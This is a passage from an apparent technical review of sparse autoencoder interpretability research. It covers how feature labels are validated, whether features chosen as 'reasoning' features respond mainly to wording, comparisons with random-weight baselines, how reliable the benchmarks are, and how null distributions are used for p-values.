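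Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one. For example, a mathematics feature might not fire on algebra because an algebra feature fires instead. These averages may be too high, since the tests left out rare features and any that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages.

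Low sensitivity may mean that the feature fires on an arbitrary subset of a concept, or that it consistently responds to a cue that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed. High sensitivity doesn't rule out a confound. If all 15 passages are complaints about refunds, the new passages will be too, and the feature will fire on them whether it responds to complaints or to the word "refund".

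### The SAE's own training data

The choice of corpus matters even before labelling, because an SAE learns features that help to reconstruct its training texts. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one with text from the Pile and the other with conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and used 400 million tokens.

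They then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from each SAE's features. This direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removing it makes the model refuse less often. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to match the direction more closely than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

The features also appeared to mean different things. Two of the chat SAE's three most important features fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the web-text SAE's top three fired on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The web-text feature closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm more than refusal. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a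 feature for them.

A general measure of quality barely reflected this. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in activations and the web-text SAE explained 75%. The training texts mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on chats using the original model, before its chat training, captured the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE of the chat model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used only one small model and one SAE per dataset. Still, failing to find a refusal feature in a web-text SAE is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent refusal.

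### Controls for labels

Testing a label on several corpora shows whether it depends on one collection of texts. The corpora should include the kind of text the researcher wants to apply the label to. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with new random draws, and treating scores with an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as unreliable.

The examples used to write a label and those used to test it should both cover the full range of firing strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for a Gemma 2 9B SAE, labels based on the whole range scored significantly better than labels based only on the strongest examples.

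Near-miss negatives are texts that don't activate the feature but resemble those that do. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) selects them with a separate model that measures how similar texts are in meaning. This method would find complaints that don't mention refunds, which can show that a label is too broad. It might miss the tax letter, which shares a word with the activating texts but not their topic. If the feature is suspected of responding to a format or keyword, the negatives need to share that format or keyword instead.

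Agreement between several labelling models is a weaker check. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it to help people decide which of 16,384 features to inspect, but they acknowledge that the models may share biases. Three models that read the same 20 complaints could easily agree on a wrong label.

As with probes, newly written texts can separate a concept from a cue that always accompanies it in the corpus. If the feature fires on the tax letter but not on the noise complaint, "customer complaints" is the wrong label, even if that label scored well before. Researchers have tested supposed reasoning features the same way, by inserting typical reasoning words into unrelated text.

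## Do features selected for reasoning respond to reasoning?

Most SAE features that researchers have selected for reasoning respond at least partly to wording that usually accompanies it. In one extensive test, inserting a few such words into ordinary text raised the values of 45–90% of the selected features. A search for counterexamples then found some for every remaining feature examined. These results are good evidence against the usual way of selecting reasoning features but weaker evidence that no feature tracks reasoning, because nobody checked whether a genuine reasoning feature would pass the same tests.

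### Earlier claims

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes SAEs for one such model, DeepSeek R1. The SAEs include features for behaviours such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a smaller version of R1 based on Llama 8B. They chose ten words typical of its reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They then scored 65,536 features by how much of their activity fell within a few tokens of these words, favouring features that responded to many of the ten. After reading examples for the top 200, they judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

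They also steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it wrote. Steering with one feature raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems. Steering with another made the reasoning on MATH-500, a larger set of problems, 20.5% longer. But nine of the ten features in the full test were chosen because they had done best on MATH-500 in a preliminary run, so the accuracy gains on that benchmark are probably overstated.

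*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also uses vocabulary to select features. It picks those that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the model. Using these features to switch strategies improved accuracy by 7 percentage points.

Selecting features that fire near "perhaps" does not separate those that respond to doubt from those that respond to the word. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) compared Galichin and colleagues' vocabulary score with a measure of how abstract a feature is. Across 98 features, the correlation was −0.214, so features with higher vocabulary scores tended to be slightly less abstract.

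### Contrastive selection

In contrastive selection, researchers run reasoning text and ordinary text through the model and keep the features whose activations differ most between the two, so they don't need a word list. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by George Ma and colleagues, tests features selected this way.

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary text from the Pile, each at most 64 tokens long. For each passage, they recorded the highest value that a feature reached on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

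$$d=\frac{\bar a_R-\bar a_N}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{(n_R-1)s_R^2+(n_N-1)s_N^2}{n_R+n_N-2}}$$

Here $\bar a_R$ and $\bar a_N$ are the feature's average values on reasoning and ordinary text, $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_R$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of passages. If a feature averages 12 on reasoning and 8 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, $d$ is 0.8. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

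They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ in each of 14 main configurations. Each configuration paired one of two sources of reasoning text (solutions to hard maths problems or answers to general questions) with one of seven choices of model and layer. The average $d$ of the selected features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so these features did separate reasoning text from other text.

But the texts differ in much more than reasoning. The maths solutions, for instance, come from AI models, while the Pile is a general collection of English text. A feature for mathematics, or for the style of AI answers, could easily make the top 100. A general reasoning feature should rank highly with either source of reasoning text, yet in the Gemma 3 models the top-100 lists from the two sources shared only 11 to 32 features. Some of the other features may have ranked just below the top 100 on one list.

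Comparing good reasoning with bad reasoning removes some of these differences but leaves others. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) selected features that separated high-reward solutions from low-reward ones. A text-only baseline matched the features, with an AUROC of 0.84, and much of the difference between the two groups was whether the solution was complete.

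### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an SAE might capture a cue better than the reasoning around it. In their simplified model, an activation from reasoning text has two parts:

$$\mathbf{h}=a\mathbf{v}_1+b\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a cue that is the same in every text, and $a$ is its strength. The second part, $b\mathbf{g}$, represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It points in a random direction, and its average squared length, $b^2$, is spread evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to the cue and to each other. The SAE already has one feature for each of the $k$ directions.

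The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ takes $\lambda/2$ off every component and removes any that are smaller, which leaves the cue's single component at $a-\lambda/2$. The typical size of each reasoning component is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which gets smaller as the number of directions grows. If $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ is the list of values that the SAE assigns to these components, their expected squared length satisfies

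$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|_2^2}{b^2}\le\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve, and $u$ is the cutoff $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of a component.

Suppose the cue and the reasoning are equally strong, with $a=b=1$, and $\lambda=0.4$. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. If the reasoning spreads over 100 directions, a typical component is 0.1, half the cutoff of 0.2. Then $u=2$ and the bound is $2\times0.054/2=0.054$, so on average at most 5.4% of the reasoning's squared length survives. With 400 directions, the bound is below 0.01%. With only four, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, but an exact calculation shows that about half survives.

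Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values. Both theorems explain why an SAE favours what stays constant over what varies, but the constant part need not be a word. If all reasoning shared a constant component, the SAE would preserve it just as well. The model assumes that no such component exists, which is part of what the experiments need to establish. The model also fixes the features in advance, whereas a real SAE learns them.

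### Token injection

If a feature responds to words, adding those words to ordinary text should raise its value. Ma and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the feature has the highest average value in reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into ordinary passages. Half of the methods add three single tokens, for example at the start or spread through the passage, and the other half use two-token or three-token phrases.
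3. Compare 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, using Cohen's $d$.

They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by the largest effect. The last column below combines the 14 configurations.

| Largest effect | Threshold | Features per 100 | All 1,400 results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $d\ge0.8$ and $p<0.01$ | 23–66 | 44 |
| Medium | $0.5\le d<0.8$ and $p<0.01$ | 6–16 | 12 |
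| Small | $0.2\le d<0.5$ and $p<0.05$ | 14–25 | 18 |
| Negligible | $d<0.2$ or $p\ge0.05$ | 10–55 | 26 |

The 45–90% figure includes every feature with at least a small effect. Fewer than half of the results reach the threshold for a large effect. In two older Gemma 2 models outside the main 14 configurations, 43–56% of the features responded at least weakly, but only 1–8% responded strongly.

$d$ compares the altered text only with ordinary text, so even a large $d$ doesn't mean that the altered text reaches the level of real reasoning. Ma and colleagues report the levels for one layer of Gemma 3 12B. The average value was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning, so injection closed almost the whole gap. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only about a third of the gap in medians. A few features with very high values probably dominate the averages.

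Chance contributes very little to the counts, even though each feature is scored by the largest of eight effects. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.063 if the words have no effect, so a value of 0.2 is more than three standard errors above zero. Even with eight attempts, fewer than one feature in 100 would reach that value by luck. A single method would still give lower counts, because a feature now counts as responsive if any one of the eight works. The difference might not be large, since adding tokens at the start had the largest effect for 69.7% of features in the configuration with a published breakdown.

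The missing controls are a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues report no test with random tokens, although inserting any three stray words disrupts a passage and might raise some features' activations. They also report no test on a feature whose meaning is already well established. A feature for dogs should respond to the inserted word "dog", so the insertion test would classify it as driven by tokens even if it also responded to descriptions of dogs that never use the word.

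A feature that responds to "therefore" might still detect reasoning, since the word is evidence that a text contains an argument and could be one of many signs the feature combines. Token injection shows that a few words are enough to raise a feature's value, but it doesn't test whether reasoning without those words would also raise it.

### The search for counterexamples

The features that barely responded to injected words went through a different test, which does include reasoning without the usual wording. It builds on an earlier method from Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, for correcting labels that are too broad. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reads passages on which the feature fires strongly, along with the feature's values on each token, and guesses what wording or structure it responds to. It then writes two kinds of text:

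- Non-reasoning text that fits the guess. It counts as a false positive if the feature exceeds half of its highest value on the original reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of strongly firing reasoning passages that keep the meaning but change the wording. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the feature stays below 5% of that highest value.

For example, if the highest value was 600, a false positive must have a value above 300 and a false negative must have one below 30. In each round, Gemini writes five texts of each kind. The search stops after three false positives and three false negatives have been found, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classifies the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or not.

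Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 features in each configuration, 248 in all. Gemini classified none as genuine and labeled 236 of them confounds with high confidence. The result was the same for 117 features from three other models.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on the phrase "First, I need to", even in a sentence about catching one's breath after running to the office. It did not fire on a paraphrase that began a similar plan with "To initiate the process". Another feature fired on formal words such as "categorize" and "thoroughly", including in a description of a corporate safety manual, but did not fire on a paraphrase about splitting a big task into smaller bits. These counterexamples fit features for wording much better than features for reasoning.

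Other counterexamples are less convincing. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet one supposed non-reasoning text begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." The speaker then plans to look up the recommended pressure, which is simple practical reasoning. Some paraphrases that are meant to preserve reasoning remove it. In one, a passage where a model plans an answer about ethics becomes a statement that the main risks arise when developers collect data. A feature that tracks planning should stop firing on that text.

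### Could any feature pass?

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on reasoning across many subjects, does not fire on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and changes little in value when the text is reworded. They acknowledge that this definition is strict. It also groups deduction, planning and thinking about hypothetical cases under one concept, although a model might represent them separately.

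The search can also reject features that are right most of the time. Gemini may write up to 50 texts of each kind, and three false positives and three false negatives are enough to end the search. Tian and colleagues found that the average feature in their smaller SAEs missed 6–8% of new texts written to resemble its examples, or three to four out of 50. Many ordinary features with good labels could therefore produce enough false negatives, though they would also have to produce three false positives.

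Most of the tested features failed much sooner than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of those searches finished within two. By then, Gemini had written at most ten texts of each kind, so at least 30% of each kind had worked as counterexamples. Gemini was looking for weaknesses, so these rates don't apply to ordinary text, but the failures were more than occasional mistakes.

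Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, come closer to providing the missing positive control. They removed the usual cue words, such as "wait", and tested whether SAE features could still detect backtracking, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." Features from two SAEs that process one token at a time detected less than 5% of the cases. Features from an SAE that averages activations over a longer stretch of text before splitting them into features detected 66%. Wang and colleagues report that features from this kind of SAE also largely ignore cue words that appear without the relevant content.

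So the model's activations contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on the obvious words, but ordinary SAE features mostly miss it. The better SAE still missed a third of the cases and would probably not meet the strict definition, and backtracking is only one part of reasoning.

This fits the limits that Ma and colleagues place on their conclusion. They tested single features chosen by contrast, and they don't rule out features that respond to a mixture of cues and reasoning. Information about reasoning could also be spread over many features. They also didn't test Galichin and colleagues' 46 features as a group. Two of their configurations used the same model and SAE as Galichin and colleagues, but they selected the features by contrast instead of vocabulary.

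### Steering

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three highest-ranked features from one layer. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Steering | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Feature 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Feature 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

Their abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is true only of feature 578. Feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by almost two thirds, to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This drop doesn't show that the model needs the feature for reasoning, because such a large change may damage the model whatever its direction, and they report no comparison with an equally large change in a random direction.

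The improvements that Galichin and colleagues found don't show what their features represent either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes steering a reasoning strategy from identifying the computation behind it. A feature that only makes a model write "wait" more often could still improve its answers. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model's answers without first finding a reasoning feature. They replaced the token that ends the model's reasoning with "wait", which made the model continue working and substantially raised its accuracy on competition problems.

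## Can untrained or random components yield interpretable features?

Yes. SAEs trained on language models with random weights produce features whose labels score about as well as the labels of features from trained models. SAEs with partly random weights also come close to ordinary SAEs on several benchmarks. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that a model or an SAE has learned anything. Some other measures do distinguish trained components from random ones, so these results don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

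### Why random comparisons matter

Passing a label test is evidence that a feature was learned only to the extent that features from untrained models pass less often. Suppose 80% of features from trained models pass, and 76% of features from untrained models do too. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature came from a trained model by 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05. If only 8% of the untrained features passed, it would multiply the odds by 10.

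Researchers can randomise either the language model or the SAE, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that these comparisons test different explanations. Randomising the language model's weights tests whether its training produced the feature, while randomising the SAE's weights tests whether the SAE needed training to reach its score. Researchers can also use random networks to calculate p-values for single findings, but the studies below mostly compare average scores.

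### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same random model, but with the trained token embeddings
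- a control, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector in place of its embedding

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random features per SAE and tested them by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the marked words fit the label. Across model sizes and layers, the AUROCs for the trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the control's. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same reconstruction result for trained and untrained versions of the smallest Pythia model.

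The features differed from those in the trained model. In the untrained model, one feature fired on the word "papers", whether the text was about essays, sandpaper or vehicle documents. In a fully random model, another fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Llama clearly mislabelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over tokens:

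$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $v$. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and didn't rise.

A feature with high entropy, meaning one that fires on many kinds of token, isn't necessarily abstract, because the control's features had high entropy and poor labels. But in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, some features of the trained version had both high entropy and high label scores, while in the random versions, features with higher entropy generally had worse labels. Averaging the label scores hides this difference.

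Heap and colleagues first called their study *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which describes the result better.

### Why text alone can produce readable features

An untrained network still gives every occurrence of "papers" the same starting vector. Suppose that an activation is a sum of a few directions plus noise:

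$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are directions for properties of the text, such as which word is present, and $\mathbf{z}$ records how strongly each property applies. Most of its entries are zero. Multiplying the activation by a random matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

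The list $\mathbf{z}$ is unchanged, and only the directions have moved. An SAE that learns the new directions can therefore still have a feature for "papers", even if the network has learned nothing about papers. Such a feature is easy to label because it fires on one word.

A real network does more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU units. SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were pure noise as when they had sparse structure, so random networks may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. Label scores were low in the control, where a word no longer had a consistent vector, which suggests that sparse structure isn't enough for readable labels.

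### Can SAEs recover known features?

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and added up about 20 of them for each activation. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, setting the number of features and the average number active at once to their correct values.

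In the more realistic version, some true features occurred far more often than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values for each activation, recovered 43% of the true features, compared with 7–9% for the other three.

These percentages make the SAEs look worse than they were, because they recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. The frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten. If an SAE recovers exactly the most frequent fraction $q$ of the features, their share of all occurrences is approximately

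$$1-10^{-4.3q}$$

That is 50–59% for the three weaker designs and about 99% for TopK.

In the simpler version, every feature was equally common, so differences in frequency can't explain why three of the four SAE designs recovered almost none of them. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, even when another design finds the right ones.

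### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that restrict what training can change:

- **Frozen decoder:** Every feature keeps a random direction. Training adjusts the encoder, which determines when the feature fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each direction can move, but must stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. Training adjusts the encoder freely.
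- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder's weights stay random. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They scored the SAEs on four measures: variance explained, the accuracy of a feature's label on 50 passages that activate it and 50 random ones that don't, the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best single feature for a concept, and causal editing. Causal editing means changing feature values to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The table compares the fully trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure for one layer of Gemma.

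| Measure | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Single-feature probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

No single baseline achieves all four scores. With a frozen decoder, BatchTopK explains only 57% of the variance and scores 0.55 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues' own tests don't fully support their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They trained each version three times and compared averages. The fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

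### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced three of the four best scores, leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $\mathbf{r}$ has the form

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random start typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given concept. By pointing $\mathbf{u}$ at the concept, training can raise the cosine to about 0.6.

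Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starts is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a match that close, but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 could still be useful. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a learned component of length 0.31, editing scored 0.68, well above the 0.55 of the fully frozen decoder, so even a small learned component seems to help considerably.

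Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. A label describes when a feature fires, and probing uses the feature's values, so both measures depend directly on the encoder. The results for these baselines therefore show that good labels and probes don't require a well-chosen decoder direction, but not that a random firing pattern would do as well.

The frozen encoder tests that more directly, and its scores are lower. About 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7, where chance is 0.5. Its best single features reached 0.64 in probing, partly because they were chosen from 73,728 features, a few of which are bound to correlate with any concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that random directions in BERT produce recognisable patterns, so it is unsurprising that some random encoders do too.

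The frozen encoder also scored 0.64 on editing, but an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because the measure averages the rate of successful changes with the rate at which other facts stay the same. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48–0.52. Hardly any of the edits worked there, so we can learn little about SAEs from the similar scores.

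### How reliable are the benchmarks?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures from *SAEBench* with three tests. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For single-feature probing, scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the table above is smaller, although averaging over three runs makes it somewhat more reliable.

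For the second test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those features. Probing did fairly well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. Two other measures did badly:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are men. Researchers remove the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. When they removed ten features, the standard number, an SAE constructed from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, the correlation with recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.
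- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the features tied to one class, such as a profession, and measures whether only the classifier for that class suffers. At the standard setting, its correlation with recovery was −0.03.

This test couldn't include label scores because artificial activations don't come from any text. How label scores relate to true feature recovery is therefore unknown.

The third test followed SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. When researchers removed 500 features, both of the poor measures declined as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design and trained each three times. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Most of these benchmarks are too noisy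 to rank similar SAEs, at least on this model.

### What the failed comparisons leave open

If a score fails to distinguish trained components from random ones, that is a reason to distrust the score before distrusting SAEs. The failure doesn't show that the two are equally interpretable. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both limit their conclusions to the evaluation methods.

This defence is convincing only if some other measure finds a difference. The entropy results are one example, and *SAE-Audit* (2026) provides another, using documents that describe clinical trials. It tested how well individual features detect named attributes of a trial, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. SAE features averaged 0.399, random directions 0.221 and the model's own neurons 0.137. But when a probe combined many features to predict whether a trial would be completed,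 the SAE's advantage over random directions was only 1.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.9.

A stricter test can also separate trained from random language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features among the raw dimensions of three models, without using SAEs. On random versions of Qwen and Gemma, none of 175 candidates reached the required score of 0.75, but 11 did on a random version of Mistral. Average scores were 0.60–0.68 for the random models and 0.76–0.84 for the trained ones. The comparison used only one random version of each model.

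Such results don't make a high label score evidence that a model learned a concept. A claim that it did is unsupported if it rests only on that score, though it may still be true.

### Do features recur in a second training run?

Another approach is to train a second SAE on the same model and look for the same features. If a feature appears in only one run, it probably reflects arbitrary choices in training as well as the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed between two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, and the SAEs shared 30% of their features.

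Other estimates vary widely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, but only 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found matches for 1.1–3.9% of features in small Gemma and Llama models. The figures depend on the size of the SAE, the matching rule and the amount of training data.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each SAE's features one to one with the reference's, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as recovered if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

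| SAE design | 5 million tokens (%) | 25 million tokens (%) | 50 million tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |

SAEs trained on less data already had reconstruction and probing scores close to the reference SAE's, and their label scores were sometimes higher. Two SAEs can therefore have similar benchmark scores while most of their features differ. In one loosely matched pair of features, the one from the 5-million-token SAE had a label about medical topics, and the other had a label about mathematics and code.

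This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random seeds, because the amount of data also changed. Two of the three example pairs have the same position in both SAEs, out of thousands of features, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent random weights. If these runs shared their starting weights, runs with independent starting weights might agree even less.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with the same data and settings but different random seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

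The labels of unstable features were more often about spelling, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, against 11.3% of the labels for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features, a ratio chosen to account for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Because each SAE divided that part up differently, it may be better to interpret these features as a group than individually.

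Checking whether a feature recurs helps show whether it is an accident of one training run, but it doesn't validate the feature's label. A feature that detects numbered options could reappear in all 96 SAEs and still be wrongly labeled "difficult questions."

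## Which null distribution tests which claim?

A null distribution tests only the relation that was broken to produce it. Shuffling the labels across all texts shows whether a score could be luck. Researchers have to shuffle the labels separately within each format to find out whether format could explain the score, and repeat the analysis on networks without the model's training to find out whether that training mattered. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a small p-value means little without a description of the null.

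### From null draws to a p-value

Researchers build a null distribution in four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's AUROC, and compute it on the real data.
2. Break the relation that the claim is about, for example by shuffling the labels, and keep everything else the same.
3. Repeat the whole analysis, including any choice of the best layer or feature, and record the new score.
4. Do this $B$ times and count the null scores that are at least as high as the real one.

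If $T$ is the real score and $T_b$ is the score in null draw $b$, the p-value in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

When Sahoo and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards another reasoning type, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as their chosen direction, so the p-value was $(1+5)/(20+1)=0.286$.

The extra 1 stands for the real score. If the claim is false, the real score is another draw from the same distribution, equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Sahoo and colleagues used 5,000 shuffles for their probe, so their smallest possible p-value was just under 0.0002, which is the value they reported.

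For very small datasets, a computer can go through every possible order of the values. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives an example with five cars, where weight and fuel economy have a correlation of −0.64. Five values have 120 orders, and 14 of them (including the real one) give a correlation at least as low. The p-value is 14/120, or 0.12, so even this strong correlation could easily be due to chance.

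A label-shuffling test assumes that every order of the labels would be equally likely if the claim were false. That assumption fails when a dataset contains, say, ten paraphrases of each question, because the ten always share a label. Researchers should then shuffle labels between groups of paraphrases, so that each group still shares one label.

### Shuffling within each format

Suppose a researcher has 500 hard questions and 500 easy ones. Multiple-choice questions make up 80% of the hard set and 20% of the easy set. A feature fires on every multiple-choice question and on nothing else. It therefore fires on 400 hard questions and 100 easy ones, a gap of 60 percentage points.

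Shuffling the labels across all 1,000 texts gives an average gap of zero, because the feature fires on half of the texts and each shuffled group gets about half of those. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\times\left(\tfrac{1}{500}+\tfrac{1}{500}\right)}\approx0.032$$

The real gap is 19 standard errors above zero, so luck can't explain it.

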